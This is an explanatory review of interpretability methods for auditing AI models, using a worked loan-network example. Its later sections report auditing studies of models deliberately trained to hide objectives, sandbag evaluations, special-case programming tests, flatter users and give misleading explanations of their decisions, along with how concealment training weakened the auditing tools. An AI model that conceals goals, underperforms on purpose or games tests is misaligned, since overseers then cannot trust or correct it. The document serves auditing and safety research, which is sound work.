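Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where its removal changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if restoring the weight there recovered at least three-quarters of the lost performance on new text, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter. In two sparse models, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the remaining weights had a rule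 that reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. The sparse models' results were much better, but at least 85 per cent of their remaining weights still had no reliable short description.

A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the sparse models' true computations.

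Limiting the number of active neurons takes less compute than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active ones pass on a value for each token. The model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as an ordinary model to match its prediction error. A language model given only a written description of a neuron correctly predicted whether the neuron would be active on new text 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in the ordinary model and 50 per cent for guessing.

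Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, and each ordinary neuron ended up mixing about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. This gives some idea of how much an auditor examining ordinary neurons has to untangle.

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model assigned "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. Eleven neurons on their own produced 95 per cent of that probability. One of them responds to hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. But when Korznikov and colleagues switched off all eleven neurons and left the rest running, "eat" kept a fifth of its original probability. A regulator who ordered this circuit removed would reduce the behaviour without eliminating it.

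### Named concepts and separate modules

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the parts before training begins. Suppose loan officers score past applications on income stability, debt burden and payment history. The lender trains one network to predict these scores and another to make the decision from the scores alone. An auditor can check each predicted score against an officer's judgement, correct a wrong one and see whether the decision changes. If the second network adds up weighted scores, a correction's effect on the total is the change in the score times its weight.

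These scores are closer to governable units than any piece of an ordinary network is. Each has a fixed location, an intended function and a calculable effect, and the lender can make someone responsible for its definition. But the network that produces the scores is still hard to divide.

How much accuracy a bottleneck model loses depends on what its list of concepts leaves out. Suppose 100 applicants have identical scores, but 50 of them have a guarantor and the list doesn't include guarantors. Five of the applicants with a guarantor would default, compared with 25 of those without. A network that could use that information would approve only the first group. The bottleneck model has to treat all 100 alike, so it either accepts 30 defaults or refuses 70 people who would have repaid.

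A score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. If the lender trains both networks together, small differences in the debt score could encode an applicant's neighbourhood. Rounding the score to yes or no would remove most of that information, but it would also remove some that is relevant to the loan. And nobody can write a complete list of concepts for a language model that has to answer any question.

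Developers can also train whole modules separately, each with its own data, tests and owner. The object detector in Kästner and colleagues' caption system, for example, has a location and a stated function, and its supplier can take responsibility for it. But changing one module can affect the whole system unexpectedly. In the caption system, correcting the detector's list made the caption worse. Training the modules together could adapt each one to the others' mistakes, but a module's function might then no longer match its original description.

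### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already contain separate blocks of weights called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the many experts. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, uses only a small share of its weights for each token. This design saves computing power, so dividing a model into experts doesn't carry the performance penalty of the sparse models.

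In a mixture-of-experts model, training determines which tokens each expert handles, and nothing requires the division to match human subjects such as law or medicine. Korznikov and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that the units active in these models remain polysemantic. Gao and colleagues note that almost all of the weights inside each expert are nonzero, so the experts are as densely connected as an ordinary network. They think that combining experts with sparse weights could make models more efficient and easier to understand.

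An expert therefore meets the first condition for a governable unit, since anyone with access to the router can see which experts processed a token. But it has no stable, known function, so an auditor has no basis for predicting what switching it off would do, and a manager responsible for it would not know what to check. A lender could log the experts' numbers for every decision, but telling a rejected applicant that the word "overdraft" went to expert 37 would not explain the rejection.

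## Whether a component does what is claimed of it

A component's label can be wrong. A "bankruptcy" feature in the lender's language model may respond instead to missed payments, which often appear in the same applications. Even a correct label doesn't show that the feature affects the decision. To find out, researchers change the component and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

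### Switching off, patching and swapping

Ablation is the simplest test. For the applicant with an income and debt of 3, setting neuron B to zero in the original loan network raises the output from 3 − 9 = −6 to 3, so the lender approves the loan instead of refusing it. But zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, so some researchers substitute its average over many cases. If neuron B's average is 2, the output is 3 − 6 = −3 and the lender still refuses. Both substitutions remove the neuron's information about this applicant, but only the first changes the decision. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that the choice of substitute value can change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task.

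Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a second input. It takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the case that needs explaining and store the activations. Here the debt is 3, A and B are both 3, and the lender refuses.
2. Run it on a changed version that lacks the suspected cause. With a debt of 1, A is 5, B is 0, the output is 5, and the lender approves.
3. Run the first case again, but give one neuron its value from the second run.

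Replacing neuron B's value with its value from the second run gives an output of 3 − 0 = 3, an approval. Replacing neuron A's value instead gives 5 − 9 = −4, still a refusal, so the refusal depended on neuron B. An auditor can also patch in the other direction. Giving neuron B a value of 3 in the approved application lowers the output to 5 − 9 = −4, so that value was necessary for the original refusal and is also enough to turn the approval into a refusal.

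Swapping activations between inputs can also test a claim about the whole procedure. Suppose someone says that the network works out whether the debt is high, stores the answer in neuron B, and refuses if it is. For three applicants with an income of 3, this account treats debts of 1 and 2 as low and a debt of 3 as high, which gives the right decision every time. The auditor then processes each application with neuron B's value from one of the others:

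| Debt on the application | Debt that supplied neuron B's value | Output | Actual decision | Predicted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Approve | Approve |
| 1 | 3 | 5 − 9 = −4 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | 3 | 4 − 9 = −5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | Refuse | Approve |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose results are predicted correctly, here 5 out of 6, or 0.83. The prediction fails in the last row because neuron A's value also falls as debt rises, which the account omits. Ordinary tests on these three applicants would not have exposed the mistake.

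A simpler score, circuit error, is the share of inputs on which a circuit, run without the rest of the network, gives a different answer from the full network. A circuit with only neuron A would output 5, 4 and 3 for the three applicants and approve them all. The full network refuses one, so the circuit error is one in three. Both scores measure faithfulness, but circuit error compares only the final answers, while the swaps also test the steps in between.

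### A refusal feature behind wrong answers

In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used tests of this kind to explain an odd failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions they gave it, each with two options. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give.

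The harmful sentence might have changed which option the network represented as correct. Or the network might have selected the correct option and then reversed the choice in a late layer, or something might have kept it from selecting that option at all.

Earlier work had found that certain attention heads select the answer to a multiple-choice question. The weight a head gives an earlier token depends on how well a query, computed at the current position, matches a key, computed at the earlier token. In an ordinary question, a "correct answer" feature in the key matches a feature in the query that indicates an answer is needed, so the head attends to the correct option and copies its letter to the current position.

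After a harmful sentence, the "correct answer" feature was weaker, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. So the network usually still represented the right answer. But the heads often attended more to the wrong option, which ruled out a reversal late in the network.

Goel and colleagues traced this to a feature they call "refuse and redirect". It is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Its presence in the queries of the answer-selecting heads reduced attention to text that activated features for harm. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

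If this explanation is right, suppressing the refusal feature should bring back the correct answers. When Goel and colleagues subtracted its direction from the activations, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. Making the change only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the feature acts where they said it did. They also strengthened the harm feature on the wrong option to push attention towards the right one, which raised accuracy to 81 per cent.

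Weakening the harm feature on the correct option should also have helped, but it did not do so consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that the network may detect harm through several features spread over many layers. They also found that the part of the activations their features failed to reconstruct interacts with the refusal feature in ways they don't yet understand. They present the study as preliminary.

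Even so, few studies of a commercial language model have come this close to finding a component that could be regulated. The feature has a location and a plausible function, and changing it had roughly the predicted effect. But a regulator would be unwise to order its permanent removal, because it also reduces attention to a user's medical symptoms. This helps explain why the model sends people to a doctor instead of diagnosing them. Goel and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice.

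The study also partly shows where the failure came from. The base model, which had not yet gone through the later stages of training, scored 100 per cent even with the harmful sentences. An investigator would therefore start with the later training, although the mechanism might have existed before it.

### When the network makes up for a missing part

A test in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. Suppose the loan network has an extra neuron between the first layer and the output:

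- Backup = (2 × debt) − (1 × income) − (1 × B), or zero if that is negative
- Output = (1 × A) − (3 × B) − (3 × Backup)

In normal use the backup neuron is always zero, because subtracting B cancels any excess debt. If the auditor switches off neuron B for the applicant whose income and debt are both 3, the backup neuron rises to 3 and the output stays at −6. Switching off only the backup neuron changes nothing either. An auditor who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But switching off both raises the output to 3 and turns the refusal into an approval.

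Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the study of network internals, treats it as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Google DeepMind lists self-repair among the obstacles to fully reverse-engineering a network, because it keeps causal tests from giving clear results.

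Patching in the other direction still reveals neuron B's effect in this example. If the auditor sets neuron B to 3 for the applicant with a debt of 1, the backup neuron stays at zero and the output drops to −4. Removing several components together also helps, and searching for the most harmful removals, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, avoids trying every combination. A regulator who ordered a component removed would have to check that the behaviour had gone, because another part of the network might have taken over the component's role.

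Patching can also produce effects that never occur in real use. In the altered loan network described earlier, neuron C is zero for anyone with a debt of $120,000 or less. Setting it to 1 for a refused applicant adds 100 to the output and produces an approval. An auditor could conclude that neuron C determines who gets a loan, although it affected no past decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which patching created such illusions by activating alternative pathways.

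### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

An explanation that passes every test with a perfect score may still have many rivals that also pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts these rivals in networks small enough for the candidates to be listed.

One network computes XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A lender might use it to flag joint applications that only one spouse has signed. There are several ways to get there:

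| Husband signed | Wife signed | At least one signed | Both signed | Husband alone | Wife alone | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm checks whether at least one spouse signed and whether both did, then flags the application if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the husband signed and whether only the wife signed, then flags the application if either is true. Their outputs are identical, but only the second algorithm has a step that singles out wives who sign alone. An auditor investigating sex discrimination would want to know which one the network uses.

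The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for logical operations that matched each neuron's activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations, which makes 45,543 in all.

So many interpretations fit partly because activations are continuous, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an activation counts as "yes". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither spouse has signed, 0.5 when one has, and 1 when both have. With a threshold of 0.25, the neuron computes "at least one signed", and with a threshold of 0.75, it computes "both signed". Both interpretations fit all four combinations of signatures.

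Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms in advance and searching for neurons that could store each one's intermediate results. They accepted a mapping between algorithm and neurons only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 1, and they found 159 such mappings, with some for each algorithm. They tested only two algorithms, though their search method allows 56 for XOR in a network of this depth.

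As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search skipped circuits that included more than about 70 per cent of the network. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one mapping.

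Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Networks with hidden layers of three neurons learned between one and six logical operations at once. The number of explanations for each operation fell significantly as the number of operations rose to four, and didn't change significantly after that. Language models use the same weights for an enormous number of tasks, so they could be less ambiguous than their size alone would suggest.

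Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. Nobody can count all the valid circuits in a language model.

### Different circuits, same computation

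Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a sequence. After "A B C D" and some other text, they saw "A B C" again and had to continue with D. Makou and colleagues ran an automatic search that starts with every connection between components and repeatedly removes those whose patching has the least effect. They ran it three times on each model with each of five token samples, four from bands ranging from rare to common and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits.

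The models seemed to copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, although the circuits found for them had different connections and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found only for one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also indicated that the models handled both in the same way. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token found different circuits, so different circuits do not necessarily imply separate mechanisms.

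In an audit of the lender, a search might find one circuit for applicants called Smith and another for applicants called Okonkwo because some surnames are rarer in training data than others. The difference would not be evidence that the model judges the two groups by different procedures. The auditor would first have to test each circuit on both groups.

Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The method detected the difference in those models. It could still have missed very small effects in the copying task, or differences between features within a single component.

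Makou and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring circuits. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and a circuit includes only three of those connections. Many studies leave all 50 working when they test the circuit. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit. An auditor who receives a circuit with a high score should therefore ask which connections outside it were left working during the test.

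The results are less discouraging than those for XOR, because the circuits in each model seemed to perform the same computation, though their connections varied. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections found in most runs. A regulator could probably rely on these connections more safely than on the result of one search, but still could not assume that they were the model's only way to copy a sequence.

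### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested very many spots without correcting for the chance that some would match by accident.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment with BERT, a language model, whose weights were random. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Although it had learned nothing, some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on them could predict this with some accuracy.

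Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the accidental correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the probe. A network with random weights still produces different activations for "superb" and "dreadful", and the probe can learn what the difference means from its own training examples. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, an auditor might train a probe that predicts an applicant's religion from the activations of the lender's model, even if religion has no effect on the model's decisions.

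Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on random networks can produce features that automatic scoring rates as interpretable. According to the paper, average interpretability scores are therefore not good evidence that autoencoders capture something extra in trained networks, although they may do so. Methods that find circuits or match algorithms to activations have also produced explanations of random networks.

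*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, and counting only what exceeds the copy's result. For probes, this eliminated some false findings and made others look much weaker. The check takes little extra work for an auditor with white-box access. However, it doesn't help an auditor choose among the thousands of perfect explanations of the XOR network, because that network had learned its task.

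### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation only needs to predict what a network will do and help people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to question whether researchers should expect a unique explanation.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for one true way to divide a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. On this view, when a larger autoencoder splits a feature into several, that isn't a defect, because different divisions may suit different purposes.

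This reply defends the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku well. Goel and colleagues wanted to know what would restore the correct answers, and suppressing the refusal feature did so in most cases. Another equally good description of the network would not change that result. The reply works less well for the lender's XOR network. An auditor who asks whether the network has a step for wives who sign alone needs a yes or a no, and the tests support both answers. Explanations that agree on every tested input can also make different predictions about new ones.

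Under current methods, a circuit may explain a behaviour without accounting for the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which would require an explanation to cover every part of the network or show that the parts it leaves out have no effect. They also favour combining several kinds of evidence. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one possible explanation, and they see no good reason to reject an explanation because it has one more neuron than its rival.

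Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract, and that it is well defined how closely a proposed explanation fits a model. If so, researchers have a sound basis for ranking explanations, though two could still tie for first place.

The evidence an audit should require depends on the claim. If a developer says that suppressing a feature stops a behaviour, the auditor can test this directly by suppressing the feature on new inputs and comparing the effect with that of suppressing a random feature. If the developer says that the model never uses an applicant's sex, one faithful explanation in which sex plays no part is not enough, because another faithful explanation may include it.

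### Can anyone understand a large network through its parts?

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the search for small mechanisms and say that years of this research have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published six months later, did provide some insight, but only into one narrow behaviour. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism, because a mechanism can exist at any level and studying small parts doesn't make larger patterns less real. They answer a philosophical objection, but don't show that anyone can understand a whole language model by studying its small parts.

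In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that the parts of neural networks are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. Cammarata helped to find one of the best-known polysemantic neurons, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

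The essay attributes most of the confusion in the early image model InceptionV1 to design faults and weak research tools, not to superposition. After Cammarata applied later design improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Much of the remaining variety has a traceable history. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron would see what seemed to be unrelated functions.

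A neuron can have positive and negative activations, and these two sides are called its poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, around 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

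The new estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on the percentages. The percentages also contrast with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that descriptions of neurons in an ordinary model predicted their activity only slightly better than guessing, although that model was very small.

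Goodfire followed the essay with more evidence. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The LessWrong author praises the work but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are not public.

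Other experts are less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

If Cammarata is right, auditors would gain a lot, because a neuron has the same location for everyone, whereas a feature depends on a particular trained autoencoder. But a list of well-labelled neurons would not explain a decision. The auditor would also need to know how the neurons work together, and the XOR experiments found thousands of conflicting accounts in a network with six hidden neurons.

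The connections between parts can also mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfectly labelled features would have to pass information through a limited set of numbers, so two features can have a strong connection even though they are never active together. Someone who read the weights like a computer program would see a step that the model never performs. Anthropic had earlier found many such unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Turner and colleagues studied them in a one-layer model, where they could measure how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps.

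Two of the laboratories that did most to develop these methods have changed their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It cited self-repair, the errors of sparse autoencoders, and the difficulty of studying models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools. It also saw no sign that networks built to be interpretable would become cheap enough to use for the leading models.

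The team now starts with a practical problem, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have given a model, and tries the simplest method first. It did not dismiss complete reverse-engineering, which it called "one bet among several". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher who works on sparse circuits, disputes claims that this more ambitious programme has failed. It cites simpler and more faithful circuits as evidence of progress, and argues that understanding a mechanism makes failures much easier to diagnose.

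Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of its reasoning.

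Anthropic also needs to investigate actual incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation influenced it. Investigators may answer such questions by examining activations from one incident, without a complete inventory of the network's parts.

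## Which kind of access finds more: controlled comparisons

After a real incident, investigators rarely learn for certain why a model acted as it did, so it is hard to measure how often examining its internals leads to the right answer. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model, giving auditors different kinds of access, and counting how many find the behaviour. They call the altered model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

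### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. Developers often train language models to write answers that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for answers that end by recommending a film. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

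*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Goyal and colleagues write that a successful team had both the model's weights and its training data.

The game is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from the network's internals. Anyone who searched the training data for film recommendations might have found a document that explained them. The features also depended on the data, because the game's sparse autoencoder was trained on those documents. Separating the contributions of the internals and the data would require giving only the weights to one team and only the data to another.

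Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. After they trained it to conceal its secret, automated questioning almost never got it to confess, even when the questioner knew the secret. Two indirect methods also failed. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a description of an assistant with strange habits. On the original model, these methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, respectively.

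The researchers found a feature inside the network that was active both where the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding an unnecessary decimal point, and on the documents describing the biases. They used a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents, which makes this result more convincing than the original one. But before the objective was planted, the feature was active mainly on chemistry and technology, so a label based on its usual activity would not have revealed the objective. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they ranked the features using prompts from the model's training data. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't already know the objective.

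The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar game with models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, a behaviour called sandbagging. Auditors with only black-box access could not identify these models. Probes and sparse autoencoders were useful but fragile and easily confounded. Further training on the test tasks worked well for removing sandbagging but less well for detecting it, and outside testers don't always have the access this training requires.

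### Fifty-six models with something to hide

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses AI agents as the investigators instead, with the 2025 game as one of its three test environments. *AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

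Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess. For half of each group they used only examples of good concealment. For the rest they also penalised confessions, and this combination proved more effective.

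The investigator was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool, so each success rate below comes from 896 runs.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
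|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three unusual ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with another model generating many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of tests by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and a white-box tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The unusual prompting methods are writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, and having it continue raw text outside any conversation. A model that has learned to conceal something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it in other kinds of text. These methods don't require access to the model's internals, but they do require more than an ordinary chat window.

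The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering (adding a direction to the activations), and the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into likely output words. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. Where the training had also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

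The success of the best black-box tool also depended heavily on how a model had been trained. This tool, which has the model continue many varied texts, exposed the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it made them produce the kind of text they had learned from. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

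### Evidence that nobody used

Several tools found accurate evidence but didn't improve the investigator's success rate. Often the investigator didn't use what it had. It never asked the model to continue raw text in two-thirds of the runs where it could. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Generating the prompts automatically helped because the investigator no longer had to come up with them itself.

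Tools could also mislead the investigator. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and many pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They detected models' excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. They were better at detecting models that agree with users who are wrong, with 41 successful runs compared with 17 for chat alone.

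Even when the investigator read the right evidence, it had to think of the right hypothesis. One model responded to impossible programming problems with code that handled only the test cases, and presented this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

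In another model, which was biased against proposals to regulate AI, features did help the investigator find the bias. With chat alone, the investigator found it in only 1 of 16 runs. When features about AI governance prompted its questions, it succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with automatically generated prompts, so an auditor wouldn't have needed to look inside the network to find the bias.

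The comparison favours the best black-box tools in one respect, because they used varied prompts that the investigator could influence with hints, while the autoencoders, the oracles and the logit lens worked on activations from 50 generic prompts. Some of the black-box tools' advantage may therefore come from a wider search, and a fairer test would also apply the white-box tools to the varied prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well.

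### When a model's own explanation is unreliable

A white-box tool can seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small language models. Each model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a particular car, based on ten fields describing the case. Its answers follow a hidden decision tree that checks one to four of those fields. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite fields the tree doesn't use.

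An agent received ten cases with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one other source of information. It wrote down the rule it thought the model was following, and another language model used that rule to predict the model's answers to the remaining 90 cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten answers | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
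|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they didn't, relevance patching gave the best results, and features and circuits were no better than having nothing extra. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

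- Gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here, I is the amount of information the tool's output gives an auditor about the model's next answer, beyond what the earlier answers and explanations already provide. If the output only repeats those answers and explanations, I is zero, and no analysis of the output can improve the predictions.

Gradients help because they measure how much each field affects the decision. Suppose the loan network also received an applicant's postcode, with a weight of zero. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 3, both neurons are active, so the output equals (5 × income) − (7 × debt). The gradients are 5 for income, −7 for debt and 0 for the postcode, which shows the auditor that the postcode doesn't affect the output.

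The other tools mostly detected which fields were present. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2 per cent of the variation in logit lens scores. Which field it was explained 47 per cent of the variation in logit lens scores.

Probes have the same weakness. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) audited a skin-cancer classifier whose training pictures had never included an artificial microscope lens. They added the lens to a growing share of the melanoma pictures in the audit data. A probe attributed up to 12 per cent of the total importance to the lens, although the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. Their method, which considers all the concepts and the diagnosis together, kept the figure below 1 per cent.

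Gradients gave a real but small advantage in *Pando*. An ordinary program with no access to internals scored between 76.3 and 78.5 per cent by taking a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten answers. Its design relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree. An auditor who knows what form a lender's rule takes may gain almost as much from that as from gradients. For rules that used four fields, every method scored only about 57 to 61 per cent.

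### Fairness gaps, false answers and lies

Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's data and computing power as well as its access. In each of three tasks, they trained a probe to act as the auditor and changed how many of the model's layers it could read, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters the probe had.

In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. This required 1,650 small classifiers, because each one gives the probe only one gap to learn from. Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and making more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points for all but the smallest probes. Reading the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

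This is expected because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs. In the earlier audit of 2,000 applicants, the estimated gap was 8 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. Adding more applicants would have reduced that margin more reliably than recording neuron B's activation for each applicant, which would have had little effect.

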